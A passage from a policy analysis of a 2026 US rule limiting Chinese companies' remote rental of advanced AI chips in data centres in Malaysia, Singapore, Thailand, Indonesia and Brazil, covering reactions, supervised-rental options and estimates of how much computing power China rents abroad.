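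Fudan University describes two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium must cover every part of the package and keep it on offer. An "on-demand" consortium forms for a particular deal and supplies only what that deal requires, so smaller companies can take part. The Commerce Secretary leads the selection and consults other officials, including the Secretaries of State and Energy.

William Kimmitt, the Commerce under secretary for international trade, said America's leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world". After the plan for worldwide chip licences became public in March, a White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the administration's policy of "encouraging export of the American AI stack". The November rule's five-country requirement is open to the same objection, though on a much smaller scale.

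Suppose a Brazilian hospital group wants to buy one of these packages and keep the servers in its own building. The supplier now needs a licence for the chips, even if the hospitals have no connection to China. If an American cloud company instead owns the servers in Brazil and sells the hospitals a service, the supplier can use the exclusion for American companies and only has to report. The rule therefore fits the export programme quite well when an American company keeps the hardware, but conflicts with it when a foreign buyer wants to own the hardware, as a government worried about relying on American cloud companies probably would.

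The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees no contradiction between the rule and spreading American technology abroad. Its announcement of the rule said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes", and the phrase "for legitimate commercial purposes" leaves room to refuse some customers. The government is also loosening controls for others. Commerce eased export controls for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, according to BIS, and a buyer in India or Poland no longer has to wonder whether BIS will start enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

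Some supporters also value the signal the rule sends, which worries critics. In a statement for the Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar said that the rule "sends a message to the CCP that America is serious". A data centre owner in Bangkok will also notice, and may conclude that buying American chips now means answering to American officials. How much business American suppliers lose depends on whether the owner can get good enough chips elsewhere, and Chinese suppliers have few to export for now.

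### What the industry has said about the November rule

There is little public evidence yet of what Nvidia, the large cloud companies or their trade associations think of the rule itself. Nvidia published its quarterly results on 17 November, the day after the rule's release. Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) lists the new export controls among the uncertainties facing Nvidia, alongside its change of leadership and pressure on its profit margins. But Nvidia's revenue and profit were well above analysts' expectations, and it raised its growth forecast, which makes a large immediate loss of sales look unlikely. It may, however, have prepared the forecast before it saw the rule.

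Nvidia is also in a poor position to lead a public campaign. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang's resignation heightened concerns about China reaching Nvidia's chips through rentals in South-East Asia. Defending those rentals loudly would draw attention to the connection. The large American cloud companies have a different reason to be cautious. The exclusion in the five-country requirement gives them an advantage over foreign competitors, which they might lose if BIS rewrote the rule.

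Formal objections go in docket BIS-2026-0628. The comment period is 60 days, shorter than the three months SIA took to file its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule after BIS published it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider raising concerns with BIS directly or through trade associations as well as in public comments.

Even the docket may be incomplete, because the Bureau of Industry and Security lets companies mark business information as confidential and file a public version without it. An operator would want to withhold the names of its Chinese customers and what they pay. Outsiders would need those facts to judge whether the rule will cost as much as the operator says.

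### Allowing rentals under supervision

The government could also allow large rentals on condition that operators identify their customers, report what they rent out and get a licence. Tan suggests a tiered version, in which strict identity checks would apply first to companies on the Entity List and their affiliates. Exceeding a certain amount of computing power would trigger an audit of the customer, and BIS would review licence applications only for frontier-scale clusters. A customer like INF Tech might then face an audit without its operator needing a licence.

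A working group at IST discussed a "tiered cloud", in which the newest chips, such as Blackwell, would come with stronger identity checks and tighter limits on location, while customers could rent older chips more freely. Members thought this "quite doable" for data centres abroad, because the government can attach conditions to chip exports, such as screened users, approved locations and auditable records.

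Sorting by chip type has a weakness, because a customer can make up for older chips by renting more of them. Measured in TPP, 5,000 H200s provide about as much computing power as 2,200 B200s, which is close to what INF Tech used. The November rule avoids this problem by counting TPP.

BIS's policy on selling H200s to China already provides a model for supervised access. Under the January rule in the Federal Register, the exporter must certify that the buyer has shown sufficient security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. According to IST, licensees must also identify and document the users, disclose who will use the chips remotely and prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS could require the same of an operator in Osaka, where compliance would be easier to check than in Shanghai.

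As written, the November rule already has most of what supervised rental would need. It requires customer checks and a licence for large rentals, and BIS can attach conditions to the licence. It mainly lacks clear criteria for approval. BIS published a list of requirements for H200 sales, but in its summary of the November rule it says only that it will review applications case by case. The rule's monthly reports also don't cover rentals to Chinese customers.

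BIS could turn the rule into a working system of supervised rental by publishing its conditions, adding regular reports on use and giving operators a safe harbour like the one BSA wanted for the Affiliates Rule. Without amending the rule, BIS could also use it to ban remote access by refusing every application.

Chinese customers might not accept supervision even if BIS offered it. IST warns that stricter identity checks increase a country's fears of foreign espionage and give it a reason to rely on its own computing power. A developer in Beijing that had to name its users and open its records to American officials might decide to use slower chips at home.

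## The objections of China and of the host countries

China's Commerce and Foreign Ministries condemned the November rule on 17 November, the day after its release. Malaysia and Singapore, which are home to many of the operators it affects, have reacted more mildly. Malaysia has told its data centres to comply, and Singapore is looking for ways to keep its companies supplied with chips.

### China's three complaints

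According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and departing from the "important consensus" between Trump and Xi. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun made much the same points. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that he also called the restrictions "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's usual term for American laws that apply to conduct abroad.

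The complaint about national security has some merit, because the rule covers harmless Chinese companies as well as defence contractors. When supporters such as Moolenaar also praise the rule for protecting America's lead in AI, they make it easier for Beijing to argue that the motive is partly commercial.

The complaint about trade with other countries is factually accurate. Tencent's $1.2 billion contract is between a Chinese customer and a Japanese provider, for chips that a Taiwanese factory probably made. The United States claims authority over the deal because the chips depend on American technology. But China is in a weak position to object to this in principle, because in October 2025 it announced rare-earth controls that would have covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. It suspended them only as part of the trade truce.

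The claim that the rule broke an agreement is the hardest to judge, because neither ministry said which commitment it meant. The truce's published terms cover tariffs, minerals and a few specific export controls, but don't include a general American promise not to issue new chip restrictions. Beijing may be referring to a private assurance, or to a looser understanding that neither side would escalate.

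### What China has threatened

The Commerce Ministry asked for talks and said China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way". Neither ministry specified any countermeasures. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*, interprets the threat to mean that China would retaliate if the United States went ahead with the limits. By that interpretation, the condition was met within two days, when the rule took effect on 19 November. But reports of the meeting between Trump and Xi that day mention no Chinese retaliation.

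Rare earths are China's obvious means of retaliation. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) cites an S&P Global figure that China had 91 per cent of the world's refining capacity for them in 2024. China has suspended some of its rare-earth controls until 10 January 2027, but controls on seven other rare earths remain in force. It could therefore put pressure on American manufacturers by approving fewer licences without announcing a countermeasure, which would make the retaliation hard to identify from outside.

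### The trade truce and the Affiliates Rule

Trump and Xi agreed the truce in Busan, South Korea, in autumn 2025, after a trade war that had briefly pushed tariffs above 100 per cent. In the main exchange, the United States capped its tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20 per cent and China promised to restore the flow of critical minerals, according to the Al Jazeera report *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

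The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments extended it by two months and agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, as The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) reports. China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026) calls the resulting clarity for businesses "important but short-lived".

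As part of the truce, the United States also suspended the Affiliates Rule, which extends the Entity List's restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. Without the rule, BIS has to list each subsidiary by name. The suspension was to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

The Affiliates Rule and the November rule both restrict companies based on who owns them, but in different ways. Suppose a Chinese group that isn't on the Entity List owns a cloud company in Singapore. The Affiliates Rule would not apply to the cloud company, but the controls on advanced chips would, because its ultimate parent is in China. If the group were on the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule would subject the cloud company to the group's restrictions, which usually cover far more than AI chips.

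The suspension also makes the Entity List less effective against evasion. Until it ends, Megaspeed's restrictions don't automatically apply to a new company that Megaspeed owns outright, although a careful supplier would treat the connection as a red flag.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that progress was easier on farm trade than on semiconductors and that both sides might want an easy success. The two leaders also issued a separate declaration with Vladimir Putin on nuclear risk and other security matters, but it did not cover trade.

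Scott Bessent gave the American account the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he listed among the trip's main achievements an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said the H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence. He also described a "robust discussion" of trade but gave no details, so it is unclear whether Xi raised the remote access rule.

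Bessent spoke of the rule as settled, saying "the remote access has been curtailed," and did not suggest that the administration might trade it away. Four days after the meeting, BIS put the Megaspeed companies on the Entity List, which it probably would not have done if it were holding back restrictions to protect the talks. No suspension or amendment of the rule had been reported by early December.

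Washington and Beijing could still bargain over the rule later. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the truce ends on 10 January. Comments on the rule close on 19 January, and existing data centres have until 17 February to get their licences. Washington could therefore offer China a modest concession, such as more time for existing rentals or a generous licensing policy, without withdrawing the rule. Bessent's remark that China had placed few orders for the H200 suggests that permission to buy more of that chip wouldn't be worth much to Beijing, though access to rented Blackwells might be worth more.

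### Malaysia

Malaysia has a lot of investment at stake. Its data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), another Reuters story. In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved data centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion). Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that this was 35.2 per cent of all the investment Malaysia approved. The United States was the largest foreign investor in that period, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with about RM38 billion each.

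The government therefore has reason to avoid a quarrel with either power. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply with the rule and that it would give investors "clear direction". But Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he had asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how the rule treats services to third parties. Johari planned to pass the answers on to all 117 approved data centre projects, some of which are still under construction.

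Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer line in parliament on 1 December. *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he was willing to accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He would reject any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Anwar said he had told Trump this at a recent meeting in Manila.

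This doesn't address the November rule, which requires licences for chips going to Malaysia but doesn't require chips made there to go to the United States. Anwar may have been describing a wider negotiation, or may have conflated two issues. Either way, his position is consistent with obeying the rule. Malaysia can welcome a Chinese data centre company, and the company can fill its building with Huawei chips, while BIS refuses to license American ones. Anwar said that Malaysia had concerns about the restrictions, but also that it had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

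The rule's effect on investment is hard to separate from that of the Megaspeed scandal. By 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, bankers told Teoh (2026) in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. Lenders were therefore reacting to the scandal and to the prospect of new controls. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out, and that projects that depended heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money.

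A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project was gloomier, telling Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". The manager also said that operators sometimes reserve more electricity than they need, because locking in the price can be worth more than the penalty for leaving power unused. So some of that capacity might never have been built even without the rule. Other people in the industry expect data centres with established customers and a broader range of services to suffer less. Malaysian data centres host social media and e-commerce applications as well as AI training, and some of that work may fit the exception for recommender systems.

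### What Malaysia and Singapore do about diversion

Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export, tranship or transit advanced AI chips of American origin. Johari said on 18 November that Malaysia had received no evidence of data centre tenants re-exporting chips in breach of American rules. He said "We cannot simply accuse" and wanted names and shipping manifests before acting.

Within about a day of BIS announcing the Entity List additions, Malaysia's trade ministry had asked the country's investment authority to tell data centres not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This goes further than the US listing, which restricts the supply of goods and technology under the EAR but doesn't by itself forbid a Malaysian landlord from renting them space. However, it is an advisory, and it is unclear how far the government would go to enforce it.

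Singapore has responded cautiously to the rule. Its digital development and trade ministries said they were studying the details, consulting with companies and American officials, and exploring ways to "facilitate trusted access" for Singaporean businesses, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). They seem to be seeking easier licensing rather than challenging the rule. Singaporean cloud companies have a strong interest in the result because their American competitors are already exempt from the five-country licences.

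Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed over "potential false declarations", according to the Associated Press, about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. The Malaysian investigation also concerns whether chips left the country. Both governments are enforcing their own trade laws against people who hide where hardware is going, which does little to limit the use of servers that are rented openly.

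### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

The positions of the Thai, Indonesian and Brazilian governments are harder to establish. A government that wants foreign investment of any kind may not mind that the rule favours American cloud companies, but one that wants its own companies to run the country's data centres has more reason to object.

American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia combined. Brazil also has a large Chinese investor in ByteDance, whose subsidiary TikTok announced plans in 2025 for a data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. That might help explain why Brazil is on the list, although BIS hasn't said so, and much of TikTok's computing is the kind of recommendation work that the rule exempts.

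### Is the risk of diversion really higher?

BIS says it chose the five countries because of their risk of diversion, but the two sides partly disagree about what "diversion" means. Johari asked for evidence of re-export, in which the chip leaves Malaysia. BIS listed the Malaysian companies over a "significant risk" that they were involved in diverting hardware to unauthorised users or uses, which can happen even if the chip is never moved.

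*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. If that is all that happened, the chips would have been at the location listed in their paperwork, and the legal question would be who really owned or controlled them.

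The public evidence varies a lot between the five countries:

| Country | Suspected diversion | Known or alleged Chinese use of data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Three Entity List additions; investigation into whether chips left the country | Chips in Johor reportedly operated for Alibaba |
| Singapore | Entity List additions, including Megaspeed; investigation into false declarations | Megaspeed is based there and serves Chinese customers from data centres elsewhere in the region |
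| Thailand | At least one Entity List addition | Moonshot, according to Michael Kratsios |
| Indonesia | No public case cited by BIS | INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips |
| Brazil | No public case cited by BIS | TikTok's planned data centre |

The case for Malaysia is the strongest. In November 2025 the US Justice Department also charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Singapore's inclusion is also easy to understand, given its role in shipping servers to Malaysia. These are still mostly suspicions. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and BIS can put a company on the Entity List without proving a violation in court.

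PT Megaspeed International, one of the companies that BIS listed under Malaysia, may have an Indonesian connection, because "PT" is the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian limited company. That is weak support for requiring a licence for nearly every advanced AI chip that a non-American company wants to install in Indonesia. INF Tech's rental there doesn't strengthen the case, because it was lawful.

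Large Chinese rentals can't be the test for inclusion either, since Tencent rented 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan, which is not on the list. BIS may have intelligence about Indonesia and Brazil that it can't publish. But "higher-than-normal" implies a comparison with other countries, and BIS gives no figures for that comparison. Brazil's government therefore can't tell from the public record what it would have to change to end the licence requirement.

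## How much Chinese AI depends on rented chips abroad

Neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes a count of the AI chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Most independent estimates are equivalent to about a million H100s, which would be between a fifth and a little over a third of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. They combine a few well-documented contracts with a lot of guesswork, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

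### Contracts with published chip counts

The largest rental with a published chip count is ByteDance's. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that ByteDance planned to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia for research and development. Nvidia had no objection. Tencent's rental is second, a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan from the provider Datasection, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. INF Tech's is third, with 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

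Researchers compare such clusters by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the world's AI computing power. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the most detailed public estimate. (The TPP figures used earlier for the November rule make it about 2.3.)

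| Customer | Location | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,800 |

Together the three come to about 133,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly an eighth of the usual estimate for all Chinese rentals. The rest is harder to count. ByteDance also uses a large Oracle cluster in Johor, whose size is the biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's calculation. Tan Ai Leng writes that the chips Speedmatrix reportedly ran for Alibaba were also in Johor, at a site owned by the Malaysian group YTL, but doesn't say how many there were.

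Company accounts give some idea of how much the region's operators depend on Chinese customers. DayOne, a Singaporean data centre company, earned 69 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer. Reuters believes the customer is ByteDance, according to 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. DayOne had just raised another $3.67 billion to expand in Johor. Revenue doesn't show how many chips a customer is renting, though, because a data centre company may be renting out only the building and its electricity.

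Nvidia, too, seems to have thought the Chinese share was high. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that in early November, before the rule came out, Nvidia began requiring its cloud partners to have at least 51 per cent non-Chinese business. Such a quota only makes sense if Chinese business was near or above 49 per cent at some partners.

### Estimates of the total

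ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, put the total at 1.03 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, within limits set by the evidence, and adds up the results. The inputs included Chinese companies' clusters in South-East Asia, tender documents, and reports about data centres in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia. ChinaTalk then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals, using a multiplier that is unavoidable but close to a guess.

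Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that China rents at least 670,000 H100-equivalents and at most 9 million. The lower bound is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Excluding chips sold to China and to companies that don't rent them out leaves about 16 million. Excluding those that cloud companies have set aside for the leading American AI developers leaves 11 million, and further deductions bring the total to 9 million.

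The 9 million figure is the world's total supply of rentable AI chips, so it would be correct only if Chinese companies were renting every one. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound.

The third estimate, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), is about 1 million H100-equivalents of remote access in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These figures come from ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site relaying a South China Morning Post report. If the forecast is right, most of the rentals that the November rule could prevent hadn't started when BIS issued it.

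The agreement between these estimates is limited evidence that they are right, because all of them have to rely on much the same press reports about the same few clusters, so a mistake about ByteDance's cluster in Johor could affect them all. ChinaTalk independently checked its overall total. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (the demand-side analysis) calculates how much computing power China would need to train its models and serve their users, and also arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But that check doesn't separate rented chips from chips inside China.

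### Computing power inside China

ChinaTalk divides its total for China into four sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

By this count, Chinese companies had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home, and chips rented abroad made up 36 per cent of their combined total at home and abroad. Rentals were the largest single source, ahead of all the chips sold by Chinese chip makers.

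A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit operations, the usual Chinese convention, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, reasonably close to the estimate of 1.8 million. But the official figure may not be very reliable. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official figure of about half that, 788 exaflops, for June 2025, and a forecast of only 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year. Either China roughly doubled its capacity in six months or officials changed what they counted.

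IFP's total is much higher, at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026. Subtracting the million rented abroad leaves 3.6 million inside China. Six months of purchases may explain part of the gap with ChinaTalk, but probably not all of it. The disagreement affects how important rented chips are, because a million is 22 per cent of IFP's total but a larger share of a lower one.

Totals of computing power also understate how useful rented chips are for training models. About half of the computing power that China imported legally comes from the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. The H20 is very good at running finished models but slow at training new ones. Smuggled chips often arrive in small lots, and Nvidia won't repair them. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, by contrast, are new, identical and in one cluster, which suits a large training run. Tom's Hardware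 reported that Chinese developers were already negotiating in January for access to Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in South-East Asia and the Middle East.

### Which models Chinese companies trained abroad

Decent evidence shows that some of China's leading developers trained models in foreign data centres, but there is little evidence of how much of their training they did there. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were using Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to train models. TechSpot links this training to Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, two of China's best-known model families. Neither company has published a breakdown of its training by location.

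The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand rests on an accusation by Michael Kratsios. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early August a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, and traces the review to K3. DeepSeek-V3 is a counterexample to dependence on chips rented abroad, since DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell in China until October 2023.

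ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over a long distance. This seems wrong to me as a general claim. The chips that have to exchange data constantly are next to each other in Johor, and the engineers in Beijing only need to send instructions and collect results.

 Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as another comment on the article suggests.

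Smaller developers may depend on foreign chips indirectly. Epoch AI studied 1,604 job advertisements from Chinese AI companies and found that start-ups were renting computing power from domestic cloud providers such as Alibaba and ByteDance. If those two lose capacity in Malaysia and move their own work back to China, they will have fewer chips to rent to other companies.

### Buying H200s instead

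The most obvious legal replacement is Nvidia's H200. Under the January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers exports to China case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, while the B200, at about 36,000 TPP, doesn't. BIS also caps shipments of each chip to China at half the quantity American customers have received.

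Approved H200 purchases could in theory replace most of the rentals. King reports a cap of 75,000 H200s per customer, and eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* cites a Reuters report that about ten Chinese companies had approval to buy them. If all ten bought the maximum, they would get 750,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three-quarters of ChinaTalk's estimate for remote access.

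But eWeek also reports that Nvidia had delivered none, because Chinese officials were discouraging purchases in order to support domestic chip makers. Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders, which suggests that this hadn't changed much. Chinese companies seem to want the chips, since IFP cites reports that they had ordered more than two million H200s by January. The main obstacle is therefore Chinese policy, which Beijing could reverse if the loss of rented chips began to hurt.

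Even then, deliveries would take time. IFP estimates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, since both need the same scarce memory. Exporters have to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders, which would be hard for a million chips.

### Huawei and other Chinese chips

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese supplier. ChinaTalk credits it with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C, together equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. The other Chinese makers, including Alibaba's chip division, Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon, add about 200,000. These equivalents are based on the chips' advertised speeds, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well the hardware and software perform in practice.

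Huawei's output of AI chips is growing but remains small next to Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates 4 per cent for 2026, on what it calls very aggressive assumptions, with Huawei making two million chips. Epoch AI also estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

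The quality gap may be narrowing faster than expected. IFP wrote in an earlier analysis that Huawei didn't plan to make a chip matching the H200 until the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since moved up its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to the start of 2027. Chinese buyers are also willing to switch. According to Fortune (2026), a survey of 60 executives at Chinese companies showed progress in replacing foreign chips, with many respondents evaluating Hygon's and Cambricon's products.

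However, more demand for Chinese chips doesn't by itself increase the supply. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, any that ByteDance buys in 2027 to replace rented Blackwells would otherwise have gone to another Chinese company. Chinese chips can replace lost rentals only if the rule leads to extra production, which the memory shortage makes difficult in the next year or two. Over five years, extra orders and government support could increase production more.

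### Smuggling

Smugglers could supply some of the missing chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It made the estimate in two ways. One starts with the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each is likely to sell.

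*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026), by Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, and a B200 uses about 1.8, so 1.5 gigawatts would be between one and two million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of chips. This whole range is above Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000, though much of it is within Epoch AI's range, and the SemiAnalysis figure may include most of 2026.

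To replace a million rented H100-equivalents in a year, smugglers would have to bring in two or three times their 2025 volume, on top of their existing trade. Epoch AI estimates that volume at 480,000 H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk at 312,000. Prices suggest that supply was already tight before the rule. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, had risen to $2.8 million by early November.

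### Small rentals and American data centres

Chinese companies can still rent up to 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, without a licence. The total depends on whether BIS applies this limit to each customer separately or to all of a data centre's covered customers together. If customers share the limit, 100 unlinked data centres could provide 76,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate. If each customer has its own limit, ten companies could rent 760,000 from the same 100 data centres. No company could easily use its scattered chips for one large training run, but it could run finished models on them.

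This fits SemiAnalysis's prediction, summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them overseas. They would keep their best domestic clusters for training and serve users from many smaller foreign sites.

Data centres in the United States could replace far more. Gardizy reports in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that ByteDance rented Nvidia chips from Oracle there, and that state-owned China Telecom sought similar deals. A million H100-equivalents is only about a ninth of King's 9 million. But much of that capacity already has customers, and American cloud companies might not want to sign large Chinese contracts while Congress is considering a ban.

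### How far Chinese computing power could fall

The table shows what would happen if Chinese companies lost half or all of their rented chips and replaced none of them. The calculations for ChinaTalk's low and high estimates both use 1.82 million H100-equivalents for computing power inside China.

| Estimate | Rented | Total | Fall if half is lost | Fall if all is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, low | 0.60 million | 2.42 million | 12% | 25% |
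| ChinaTalk, middle | 1.03 million | 2.84 million | 18% | 36% |
| ChinaTalk, high | 1.80 million | 3.62 million | 25% | 50% |
| IFP, October 2026 | 1.0 million | 4.6 million | 11% | 22% |

Chinese companies are unlikely to lose all their rented chips. ChinaTalk's estimate includes some chips in American data centres, which the rule mostly doesn't reach, and the rule exempts recommender systems. BIS may also grant some licences. The column for losing half is a better guide, and it also applies if Chinese companies lose all their rentals but replace half of them. Losing 10 to 25 per cent of their computing power would be a real setback, but they would still have most of it.

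The effect on growth could be larger. IFP expects China's total computing power to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, including 2.8 million accessed remotely. If rentals stayed at 1 million, the total would be 7 million, or 20 per cent lower. If they disappeared, it would be 6 million, which is 32 per cent lower but still well above the 4.6 million of October 2026. If the rest of the forecast holds, the rule would slow the growth of China's computing power but not reverse it.

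It is much harder to say how losing rented chips abroad would affect Chinese models. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, partly, it says, because Chinese developers distil stronger models. The short lag despite such a large gap suggests that losing another fifth or third of their computing power might set Chinese developers back by weeks or a few months rather than years.

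Losing access to rented chips abroad would hurt some Chinese companies more than others. ByteDance appears to rent more than anyone else, so it has the most to lose. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (2026), Yang, of The Information, tells Leong that DeepSeek and Moonshot already have more money than computing power to spend it on. They can't easily fix a shortage by spending more.

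Early market signs suggest the rule is having some effect. Chinese companies hurried to reserve foreign capacity just before it came out, 황 reports. By 25 November, rental prices for B300s were falling and Asian data centres were looking for American customers (Stan 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At the price Tencent paid in Japan, that would be about 157,000 B200s, or 390,000 H100-equivalents. This conversion is very rough because contracts differ in length and some of the delayed business may go ahead once BIS grants licences.

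### The missing data

Cloud companies know most of what researchers are trying to estimate. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would tell it. King isn't aware of any provider that gives the US government this figure.

BIS should soon know more, because operators with large Chinese customers need licences by 17 February 2027 and their applications should show who rents how many chips and where. BIS could publish the totals by country without naming anyone. It would also need to separate training from recommendation work, and to collect figures on Chinese rentals inside the United States, which no licence application under the rule will cover. How much Chinese companies rely on rented chips abroad also depends on how many H200s Beijing lets in and how many chips Huawei makes beyond its existing plans. If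 rental prices outside China stay low while black-market prices inside it keep rising, that would be good evidence that Chinese companies haven't found a replacement.

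## Whether the Commerce Department has the legal power

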